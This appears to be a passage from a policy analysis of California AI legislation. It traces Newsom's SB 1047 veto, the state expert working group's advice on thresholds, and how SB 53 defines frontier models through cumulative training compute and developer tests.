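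Wiener had a stronger complaint about timing. He said he would have welcomed these criticisms while the legislature could still amend the bill, and he told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his office during the process. By then he had met the bill's leading opponents and changed the bill substantially. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said California could have started with rules for the biggest models and extended them later.

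The journalist Kelsey Piper, also quoted there, defended the narrow scope. She argued that there are good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping barriers to entry low for startups and small businesses. Mowshowitz found it bizarre that Newsom had warned about the bill's effect on small developers and then faulted it for exempting them. He doubted that a lower threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign.

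Piper and Mowshowitz both suspected that lobbying was the real reason for the veto. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress had opposed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). But their opposition doesn't prove why Newsom acted, and whether his arguments are sound doesn't depend on his motive.

The supporters' best answer on substance was Heim and Koessler's first-filter argument. They call it "misguided" to ask whether capability tests would be better than a size threshold, since a law can apply the threshold first and then the tests. This answers the complaint that the bill covered too much fairly well, because later tests can clear a harmless model. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the bill covered too little, because a dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches those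 tests.

To answer that complaint, supporters also had to argue that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this argument explicitly. It accepts that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but says the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If that pattern holds, the state will see new dangers in the largest models before smaller ones catch up. But the argument is about general-purpose language models, so it offers little reassurance about a specialised biology model.

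### What definition Newsom might have accepted

Newsom proposed no definition, and his letter supports more than one approach. His remarks about critical decisions and sensitive data suggest a law on high-risk uses. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), published the same day, also suggests this approach, since it reports that he enlisted three academics to help develop guardrails for the "deployment" of generative AI. Such a law would have covered small models used in hospitals but not large ones used in customer service. It would have done little about a general model that anyone can use to cause harm.

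Newsom's call to evaluate "actual risks" suggests a test of what a model can do. The performance test that Wiener dropped from SB 1047 in June 2024 was close to such a test.

A third possibility is a count of operations combined with other evidence. Newsom criticised the bill for "focusing only on" large and expensive models, which doesn't exclude size as one factor. He also wanted rules that could adapt, though he didn't mention the state agency's power to change the bill's operation figures. At most, the letter shows that he would probably have accepted a definition that considered tested abilities or deployment and that the state could revise. It doesn't rule out including 10^26 operations in such a definition.

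### Newsom's position when he signed SB 53

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) doesn't mention operations, model size or the smaller models he had worried about in 2024. It describes the law's subject as "advanced" AI systems and "frontier AI models". Newsom credited the expert report he had commissioned after the veto, which recommended combining compute with other measures, and said that SB 53 built on it.

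SB 53 partly met one of Newsom's earlier objections. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year based on technological developments. The legislature would still have to act on those recommendations.

Newsom's other objections to SB 1047's scope apply equally to SB 53. The law doesn't cover a small biology model, however dangerous, but it covers a frontier model even if the model only answers customer service questions. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to deployment, as the California State Assembly's committee analysis shows, but only of models that already count as frontier models.

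The duties changed far more between SB 1047 and SB 53 than the threshold did. SB 53's duties are much lighter, so it matters less if the law covers a harmless model by mistake, and Newsom could consistently have rejected a rough threshold in 2024 and accepted one in 2025. But lighter duties don't explain why he would accept a law that misses dangerous small models. Either the expert report changed his mind about that risk, or the risk had never concerned him as much as the burden on developers.

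In September 2026 Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Such assessments are closer to the evaluation of "actual risks" that he called for in the veto letter. In a signing statement reported by CIO Dive, he justified action by citing the "scale and potential consequences" of the technology.

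## The expert report: compute combined with other measures

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to study how California should govern advanced AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024), said in a December update that it planned to give the governor and legislature a final report by summer 2025. It published a draft on 18 March, received more than 60 responses and released the final version on 17 June.

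*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular bill. Most of its advice concerns transparency, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Its "Scoping" chapter, on how a law should decide whom it covers, recommends no specific number of operations and mentions 10^26 only as an example.

### Four kinds of threshold

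The group's basic advice is to choose a measure that fits the law's purpose. To protect startups, legislators can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they can test models for that ability. If they are worried about large-scale disruption, they can look at how people use a model. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible measures into four kinds and give a parallel from existing law for each.

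| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Parallel in existing law | When a developer knows the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury records | Before training |
| The cost of development | Computing used in training | A plant needs a permit if it emits 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry | Before training, as an estimate |
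| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
| Effects in use | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties | After release |

The pollution parallel is a loose one, because tons of pollutant are close to the harm itself, while training operations are only an input.

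A headcount threshold exempts companies that lack the staff to comply. But it would also exempt small companies with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and the group notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are fairly small by headcount too. It could also cover a huge bank that is only trying out AI, because it counts all employees.

A threshold on development costs covers expensive models and exempts most small developers. But it also exempts equally capable models that cost less to develop, and it covers expensive models that can't do anything dangerous.

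Testing the model itself is the most direct way to measure the danger of misuse. A test could identify a small model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities and clear a large one that isn't, but it is hard to decide which tests to trust. The group thinks that the American and British government institutes that test models before release could provide some guidance, as could the safety frameworks in which companies set their own danger levels.

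Counting users would identify the models that many businesses depend on. The group adds that the kind of use matters too, such as use in hiring, housing or criminal justice. But a model with few users could still help one of them build a weapon. Developers of open-weight models may not know how many people use their models, so the state would need another way to monitor the market.

Developers learn the measures closest to harm last, and a developer can't carry out a duty during training if it finds out only after release that the duty applied. SB 1047's duties began before training, but SB 53's transparency report is due when the model is released, and by then the developer could have test results. The need for an early estimate is therefore a weaker reason to rely on a count of operations in SB 53 than it was in SB 1047.

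Besides timing, the group considers whether people agree on how to measure something and whether anyone outside the company can check it. It cites research on an earlier New York AI rule, which let companies decide whether they were covered and led to widespread "null compliance". Outsiders can check a developer's risk test result by repeating the test, but checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's chips, and the size of the training data may be impossible to check.

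### What the group said about training compute

Short summaries can make the group seem more in favor of training compute than it was. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), training compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers, and the group "cautions against" thresholds based on properties of the developer. The final report supports both statements, but with important qualifications that the summary omits.

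Bommasani and colleagues advise that cost thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone". Like Heim and Koessler, they say compute can be measured fairly authoritatively, estimated early and possibly verified by outsiders. They then list five problems. Three are familiar from the debate over SB 1047: training methods keep improving, so a threshold may need very frequent updates; risk also depends on how developers distribute a model and how people use it; and developers are shifting some of their computing from training to use. The other two are that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, take very different amounts of compute, and that distillation and training on data generated by other models make compute harder to count.

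The group concludes that "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they may work best as an initial filter, and it cites Heim and Koessler, who hold this position.

The group calls compute the "most attractive option" only in comparison with other measures of development cost, such as dataset size or money spent, which are harder to apply consistently to different developers. It doesn't rank compute above tests of the model or measures of its use, which it calls "promising" but not yet practical.

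The group gives SB 1047 as an example of a monetary threshold but doesn't mention that the bill also counted operations.

The caution about developers is also narrower than the summary suggests. The group calls "generic" developer thresholds generally undesirable and cautions against "customary" measures "that do not consider the specifics of the AI industry". This does not rule out a company measure that applies only to businesses that have already trained a very large model.

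DeepSeek, the group's main example against developer thresholds, is also a problem for compute thresholds. The group lists DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 among eight examples of frontier models in March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, whose original training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Both totals are less than a tenth of 10^26 operations, so a law with that threshold would have missed at least two of the eight models.

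### The March draft and the responses to it

The March draft already discussed combining compute with other measures. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed this in its response (CDT, 2025). It also noted that developers increasingly release small updates to existing models. One update may not warrant its own report, but several together can change a model considerably. CDT suggested requiring reports at regular intervals as well as at major releases.

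Other respondents disagreed about compute thresholds. Some thought they were useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but everyone who commented on them accepted that they had significant flaws. In the final version, the group strengthened its criticism of using compute alone and put more emphasis on updating thresholds. It also added references to distillation, more efficient training methods and how a model is used. In a footnote, it suggested that lawmakers may want to give a company that modifies someone else's model different duties from the original developer.

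Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, sent detailed comments on thresholds in their own names. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, they preferred a threshold that combined compute with other measures to one based on the developer. They thought capability tests would complement compute best, because such tests track risk more closely.

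The report also addresses the concern about computing at the time of use. If two models use the same amount of computing per question, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Training compute therefore still helps predict ability, even though it no longer determines it alone.

Arnold and Bernardo called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They argued that without it, a law could come to cover large models that experts know to be harmless and miss small ones that have become dangerous. They recognised that companies fear sudden changes, that legislators fear an agency will extend the law to ordinary chatbots, and that the agency may lack expertise. They recommended reviews at predictable intervals, a competent agency with enough resources, and a clause in the law limiting updates. For example, the clause could let updates cover only the most advanced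 models in at least one field and models that substantially increase a named risk.

The expert report mistakenly claimed that the definition in the final draft of SB 1047 could be updated only for inflation, and used this as an example of how easily lawmakers forget to allow for updates. The enrolled bill also let a state agency change the number of computing operations in the definition.

Arnold and Bernardo also suggested ways to narrow a law without moving its threshold. Lawmakers could exempt some groups completely, give smaller companies lighter duties, or release a model from some duties if it had been in use for months without contributing to the relevant risk. They proposed four more criteria for choosing a measure: how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how easily companies can tell whether they are covered, and how well it will hold up over time.

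The group didn't add these criteria to its final list, which still has only timing, agreement on measurement and outside verification. It did advise lawmakers to allow replacing the measure itself as well as the number, but it didn't say which agency should do this. Its main example of flexibility is the EU's AI Act. By default, the act treats a model trained with 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, but the regulator can also consider test results, the number of users and several other factors. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a risky model that meets no numerical threshold.

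### How far the group answered the veto

The group responds to Newsom's worry about small, specialised models by advising against relying on compute alone. Something like the EU's scientific panel could identify a dangerous small model, but the group doesn't explicitly recommend that California create one. It also offers no workable threshold for a specialised biology model. DeepSeek doesn't fill this gap, because it is a small company that makes large general-purpose models.

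The group gave a better answer to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored high-risk settings and sensitive data. If a threshold should fit the purpose of a law, different laws can use different definitions. A law about unfair hiring can depend on how employers use a model, and a law about weapons can depend on what a model can do. Using compute only as a first filter also partly answers the complaint about burdening basic functions, provided that closer scrutiny can exempt a harmless model from some duties.

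Newsom had also asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues collected evidence that the risks had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. The following month, Anthropic reported adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

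This evidence shows the direction of change but doesn't support any particular threshold. The group reported that experts disagree about whether progress will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and it didn't estimate how much training would produce a given dangerous ability. It also didn't supply the justification for 10^26 that Hooker had found missing. In response to Newsom's demand that regulation keep pace with the technology, the group recommended that lawmakers be able to revise any threshold they choose.

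### SB 53 and the group's advice

When the group finished its work, SB 53 was mainly a bill to protect whistleblowers. Wiener expanded it in July. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) describes the new version as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. That version covered any developer that had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The committee's amendments added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September lawmakers had raised the test to $500 million, one of several changes in response to opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025).

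SB 53's revenue test applies the group's advice in its own way, though it may look like the kind of developer-based threshold the group cautioned against. The group names revenue as a suitable measure for protecting startups, which was the committee's purpose. The test also applies only to companies that have passed the operation threshold, so it can't cover a bank that is only trying out AI.

The group's other objection still applies, because a company with little revenue can build a dangerous model. Under the amended July version, a company with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would have escaped all the developer duties. The final law puts it in the lower tier of developers, which avoids the heaviest duties. This is in line with Arnold and Bernardo's suggestion of lighter duties for smaller companies.

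SB 53 departs further from the advice in how it combines its measures. The EU can use its additional criteria to cover a model below the operation threshold, but California uses its revenue test only to lighten the duties of developers with models above it. The final law doesn't cover smaller models, whatever their test results or number of users. The July version was slightly broader because a developer with one model above 10^26 operations also had duties for its smaller general-purpose models, although it could exclude those it considered low-risk from its safety protocol.

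Capability tests do play a part in the duties SB 53 imposes. A large frontier developer must describe how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it responds if they could. This resembles the two-stage system that Transformer defended, in which a threshold is followed by tests. But under SB 53 the developer decides what level of capability counts as dangerous, and the law still covers a model whose results are reassuring.

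The final law is also harder to update than the July version would have been. Bennett explains that the July version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, with a preference for definitions that companies could apply early and easily and that outsiders could verify. These are essentially the group's three practical criteria. Adding poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, would still have required new legislation, a limit of the kind Arnold and Bernardo wanted.

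Lawmakers replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature. The department can propose a different measure as well as a different number, as the group advised. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

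## SB 53: adding later training to the original run

SB 53 kept SB 1047's figure of 10^26 operations and added a rule that the total includes later training as well as the original run. In section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, subdivision (f) defines a "foundation model", and subdivision (i) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

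### Foundation models and the 10^26 line

In the text that AGORA archives, a foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The act doesn't explain these phrases. The kind of large language model behind a chatbot clearly meets all three conditions. A model trained only on protein sequences probably fails the first two, however many operations its training took.

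SB 1047 had no such conditions. It applied its computing threshold to any "artificial intelligence model", as the committee analysis from the California State Assembly shows. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 overlooked small, specialised models, but SB 53 leaves out specialised models of any size.

The second condition depends on what the developer intended, so a company could try to argue that it designed a model only for writing software. This argument would be weak for most coding models, because developers build them from general language models and they can still answer questions about history or chemistry. It would be stronger for a model trained from the start on a narrow kind of data.

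The threshold is "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". An operation in an 8-bit number format counts the same as one in a 16-bit format, so switching to the faster 8-bit format saves a developer time and money but doesn't lower the operation count. Under SB 1047, the same switch could have brought a model below the $100 million cost threshold.

The act calls this total a "quantity of computing power", which can lead to a common confusion with chip speed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes large developers as those with access to 10^26 operations *per second*. The statute doesn't say "per second", so the error shouldn't affect anyone's duties.

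### Why later training counts

The second paragraph of subdivision (i) requires the compute total to include the original training run, later fine-tuning, later reinforcement learning and any "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". *California's SB 53*, a commentary from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls this total "cumulative compute".

The main argument for a cumulative count is that companies could easily avoid a threshold that covered only the original run. A company could stop that run at 9 × 10^25 operations and do the rest of the training afterwards under another name. SB 1047's wording left it unclear whether this would have worked, but it doesn't work under SB 53 because the later training counts toward the threshold.

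The boundary between the two stages also depends partly on labelling. Developers often finish the original run by training on more carefully chosen data, and a company could reasonably call that period the end of pretraining or the start of fine-tuning. Under a cumulative count, the total is the same either way.

Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only the original run. They worried that training compute for a shared model would be counted repeatedly, but this matters less under SB 53, because a company becomes a frontier developer only if it does enough training of its own. Their objection about evidence still applies, since research on original runs doesn't show that 10^26 operations split between pretraining and reinforcement learning predict the same abilities as 10^26 in a single run.

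A cumulative count is also harder to forecast. A developer plans an original run months ahead but may keep training a released model for as long as customers use it, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it later. This would have been a serious problem under SB 1047, whose duties began before training, but it is a smaller one under SB 53 because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, that law's obligations centre on deployment.

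### How the definition changed during 2025

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records Senate amendments to the bill in February and March, and PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four Assembly versions, dated 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September.

The 8 July version of the bill defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It already included the three conditions for a foundation model but had no rule on later training. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out that it also had no dollar threshold, unlike New York's RAISE Act.

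The Assembly privacy committee proposed both the counting rule and a revenue test for its hearing on 16 July. In its analysis, the committee explained the revenue test at some length but gave no reason for the counting rule, which appears only in the text of the amendments. The obvious purpose is to prevent evasion, but this is an inference from what the rule does.

The same amendments deleted a legislative finding that 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier of foundation model development" and covers only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. That finding, briefly part of SB 53, asserted that the threshold fitted the market but didn't give the justification Hooker had looked for. The final law contains neither the assertion nor a justification.

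The September amendments changed the threshold's purpose. In July, it determined which companies the bill covered, so a covered company's smaller foundation models could come under the bill too. By 5 September, lawmakers had removed foundation models below the threshold from the bill, created the term "frontier model" and moved the counting rule into its definition. The committee's new analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

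This made the counting rule more important. Under the July text, a company that clearly had one model above the threshold had little reason to care about the exact count for its others. The final law makes the developer's duties depend on each model's count, so uncertainty about what to include can leave it unclear whether a particular model needs a transparency report, even when the company is clearly a frontier developer.

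Wiener told the committee on 11 September that limiting the requirements to models above 10^26 was "consistent with what we did with SB 1047", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The two bills use the same number but differ in how they count towards it. Wiener also said that, as an exception, the whistleblower protections would apply to smaller models. The committee's analysis describes those protections as covering employees of frontier developers, so the exception probably concerns the smaller models of companies that also have a large one.

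The legislative papers from that week don't reliably reflect the final wording. The September committee analysis omits the counting rule from its summary of the definition. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still quotes Wiener's office as saying that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope, a power that the latest amendments had removed. California courts sometimes consult such papers when a statute is ambiguous, but these would be of little help in interpreting the counting rule.

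### What SB 53 dropped from SB 1047

Lawmakers left out three parts of SB 1047's definition:

- The $100 million cost floor.
- The separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, which was 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.
- The category of "covered model derivative", which made the original developer responsible for some modified copies.

Without the floor, a model stays covered even if the price of computing falls. SB 53 also replaced fines based on the cost of training with fines capped at $1 million per violation, so nobody needs to work out what a training run would have cost at market prices. The definition doesn't set a minimum spend, although the sponsors told the Senate that the bill applied only to companies "spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" on training. That may describe the developers of 2025, but companies will be able to cross the threshold for less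 as computing gets cheaper.

Dropping the fine-tuning threshold mostly helps companies that build on other people's models. Under SB 1047, enough fine-tuning of a covered model would have given them all the duties of a developer. Under SB 53, fine-tuning only adds to the model's total training compute, and even 4 × 10^25 operations of a company's own training aren't enough to make it a frontier developer.

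By removing derivatives, SB 53 avoids the apparent drafting error in SB 1047 that left cheaply fine-tuned copies in no category. But it doesn't clearly establish who is responsible for modified copies. If someone downloads an open-weight frontier model and spends $2 million fine-tuning it, the result is probably still a frontier model, because its training took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the act doesn't specify whether the altered copy still counts as one of the original developer's models.

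### Which modifications are material

The counting rule is a single sentence, and several of its terms are open to dispute. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* points out that the Department of Technology can't make its own rules on scope. A court or the legislature would therefore have to settle what the terms mean. In practice the Attorney General's view will matter first, because that office brings the civil actions.

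The word "material" could apply to the whole list or only to the last item. If it applies only to the last item, all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count, however minor. The phrase "any subsequent fine-tuning" supports this reading. If it applies to the whole list, a trivial round of fine-tuning doesn't count. The phrase "other material modifications" supports this reading because "other" implies that the first two items are also material modifications.

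The broader reading is easier to apply, since a developer can add up the operations from all its training without judging the importance of each round. The choice of reading will rarely affect the result, because a trivial round usually takes few operations. It could matter for a model just below the threshold or one that has had many small updates.

It is harder to say when one of the "other" modifications is material. The test could be the number of operations it takes or its effect on what the model can do. Continued training on new general text, which a developer might not call fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, should count on either test if the run is long.

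SB 53 measures the computing with which a model "was trained", so changes that involve no training, such as connecting the model to a search engine, should add nothing to the count, even if they make the model much more useful. SB 1047 defined "post-training modification" to include giving a model new tools, removing its safeguards or combining it with other software, but SB 53 has no equivalent definition.

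### Attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts and then has its weights adjusted. Only the second step changes the model. A developer could argue that the first step is ordinary use, because it involves the same arithmetic as answering a customer, and so does not count as training under the law. The act's definition of a model weight as a number "adjusted through training" gives this argument some support.

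The argument for counting both steps is stronger. The rule covers computing "for" reinforcement learning, which requires attempts that can be scored, and a developer produces those attempts only to train the model. The same reasoning would also count the operations of a second model that scores the attempts, though that is a bit further from the ordinary meaning of training a model.

By the rule of thumb from the first section, producing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. Leaving out the operations used to produce attempts therefore lowers the count by a quarter if the developer trains on every attempt, and by more than three quarters if it produces ten attempts for each one it trains on.

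### Successive versions of a model

Developers often release a model, train it further and release the result as a new version. Suppose the second version starts from the first version's final weights, and the third from the second's. On the most natural reading of SB 53, the third version's compute total includes the original run and every later round of training that contributed to its weights. This reading fits the text, which covers "any" subsequent fine-tuning, and it keeps a company from avoiding the threshold by renaming the model after each round.

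A developer might reply that "a preceding foundation model" is singular, so the count should include only the original run and the changes made to the immediately preceding version. This would be odd, because the second version's fine-tuning would count toward the second version's total but not the third's, even though the third still has whatever the model learned from it.

A model's total should include only the training that led to that model, not everything the company has ever trained. If a developer makes a coding version and a medical version from the same original model, each version's total should include the original run and its own fine-tuning, but not the other's. A model trained from new random weights should start from zero, even if the company learned a great deal from earlier models.

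### Training by another company

Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The result is a frontier model only if the second company has to include the first company's operations.

The sentence seems to count the original training run whoever performed it, but later modifications only if the developer made them. The words "the developer applies" most naturally describe only the later modifications, and the preceding model is "a" foundation model, which need not be the developer's own. On this reading, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the result is a frontier model. On the opposing reading, the whole rule covers one developer's work, so the second company counts only its own 2 × 10^25.

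In the July amendments, the rule covered modifications "to a preceding foundation model", without saying who made them. Lawmakers later added the words "the developer applies", apparently to exclude some modifications by other people, but they didn't add a similar limit to the original run. Law firms' summaries can obscure this change. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), for example, refers to modifications "applied to the model", which is closer to the July wording than to the law.

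Including the original run is therefore the better reading, but it often has no practical effect. Neither company in the example has used enough computing power of its own to be a frontier developer, so the result could be a frontier model for which nobody has any duties. The reading matters when the second company is already a frontier developer because of another model. That company must then publish a transparency report for any new frontier model it deploys, including one it built from a competitor's weights.

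The wording is harder to apply if a third company slightly fine-tunes the second company's model. "The developer" is then the third company, so a strict reading would leave out the second company's 2 × 10^25 operations, and the model would fall back below the threshold. A court could avoid this result by reasoning that the total "shall include" the listed computing, which doesn't have to mean that it excludes other computing used to train the model.

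### Training by a teacher model

In knowledge distillation, engineers call the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student. One could argue for adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total because the student's abilities come partly from the teacher's training, and SB 53 is meant to address dangerous abilities. The teacher might also count as a "preceding foundation model".

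But the rule counts modifications applied to that preceding model, and distillation usually leaves the teacher unchanged. The student has its own weights and original run. The July committee analysis compares SB 53 with the RAISE Act, whose text at the time had a separate rule for some distilled models, so California lawmakers had an example of such a rule and didn't adopt one. In the final act's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models "behind the frontier" may become dangerous and that this could require more legislation. A court is therefore unlikely to add the teacher's training to the student's count.

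It is less clear whether the operations the teacher uses to write the student's training material count. If computing "for" reinforcement learning includes producing the attempts, computing "for" the original training run could include producing the text that the student learns from. A developer could answer that producing this text is data preparation, like scanning books, rather than training. The argument for counting the operations is somewhat stronger when the developer itself runs the teacher to produce the text. It is weaker when the developer buys or downloads text that another company's model has already produced, since the developer may have no way of knowing how many operations that took.

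### Substantially modified versions

SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This rule is easy to confuse with the cumulative count, which determines whether a model is a frontier model at all. The reporting rule determines when a model already above the threshold needs another report, and it doesn't specify how many operations make a modification substantial.

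A change can therefore matter for one rule and not the other. A short round of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards adds almost nothing to the count of operations but could well be a substantial modification. A long round that slightly improves the model's grammar adds more operations but may not need a report.

Both rules apply when later training takes a released model across the threshold. The earlier version wasn't a frontier model, so the later one is a new frontier model rather than a modified version of an existing one. If the company is a frontier developer, it has to publish a report when it deploys that version, even if the last round of training changed the model very little.

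Large frontier developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. Each company can therefore propose its own test, but it must then follow that test or risk a penalty for violating its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications but don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they use.

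The act also doesn't say which earlier version to compare with. CDT had warned the governor's expert group that several small updates can together change a model considerably. A developer that compares each version only with the one before it might never have to report such a series. Comparing with the last version that had a report would avoid this. It also fits the purpose of the duty better, since the public would otherwise rely on a description of a model that the company had gradually replaced.

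## SB 53's developer tests: start of training, affiliates and revenue

Under SB 53, a developer has to decide when a modified model differs enough from the old one to need a new report. Some writers think the law should avoid such questions by regulating companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, wrote the paper with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House science office. It came out in July 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly.

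### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a rule about models misses much of the danger, which comes from how a company behaves. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such a person. Two of its models might also be safe separately but dangerous together. Their example is a very capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some.

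They compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law places duties on many financial firms themselves, and those duties vary with the firm's size. What a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory rarely makes it riskier, so drug law starts from the individual product. They think frontier AI is closer to banking, because both the systems and the attacks on them keep changing after release.

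They also expect the operation count to get harder to apply. Lawmakers would have to say, for example, whether the count includes computation repeated after a fault, or updates to a model that keeps learning while people use it. Two states with the same threshold could answer differently, and one state's law would then cover a model that the other's does not.

Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They think lawmakers would need to revise this figure less often than a threshold for models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products. A legislator with no technical training can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. A spending threshold mostly avoids the problem of deciding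 when a modified model counts as a new one, because a covered company would report regularly on any dangerous new abilities in whatever it was training, storing or releasing.

Newsom's veto letter pointed towards a different kind of law, one that applies when a model has dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of this approach because it would reward developers for not looking for those abilities. The public currently learns about them largely from the developers' own tests.

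A test based on a developer's revenue can miss a new firm that earns little but builds a dangerous model. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, raised this objection to SB 53 in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in September 2025. They wanted the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size" and cited DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. But DeepSeek's models at the time were far below 10^26 operations, so the operation threshold would exclude them regardless of the company's revenue.

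Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a good part of the objection. They say company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risk. Strict controls on owning or using capable models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They would still want special rules for the biggest developers, whose work would carry some unique risks.

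That is a fair defence of regulating the biggest spenders, but it concedes the point about everyone else. How much this matters depends on what the law measures. SB 53 uses revenue, so a startup with $3 billion from investors and no customers would not meet its revenue test, though it could easily meet a spending test.

SB 53 is only partly a company law, though. It resembles a mixed design that Ball and Ramakrishnan think could be a sensible intermediate step, in which training one large enough model brings a developer under the law and the duties then extend to the company's conduct. Large developers in California must publish their approach to internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using their own models internally. The act has no specific rule on protecting secret training methods, one of their paper's main examples.

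### Who is a frontier developer

In the text that AGORA archives, a frontier developer is a person who has trained or "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to pass the 10^26 threshold. In law, a "person" includes a company.

The second condition concerns what a company does with its chips, so owning them is not enough. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection obscured this in its September analysis by describing a frontier developer as someone with "access to" the necessary computing. A cloud company that rents out chips has access to far more than 10^26 operations, but it isn't a frontier developer unless it trains or starts training a frontier model.

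A company that begins a training run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, because it has initiated the training and intends to use enough computing power. The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but the words "initiated" and "intends" must refer to the model that the company means to finish. They would have almost no effect if the test applied only after a model had been trained past that threshold.

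Suppose the results disappoint and the company stops at 5 × 10^25 operations. It became a frontier developer on the first day of training, but it has no frontier model, because the total is only half the threshold. Most of the act's duties therefore do not apply. The company can release the model without a transparency report, and the act encourages but does not require it to report incidents.

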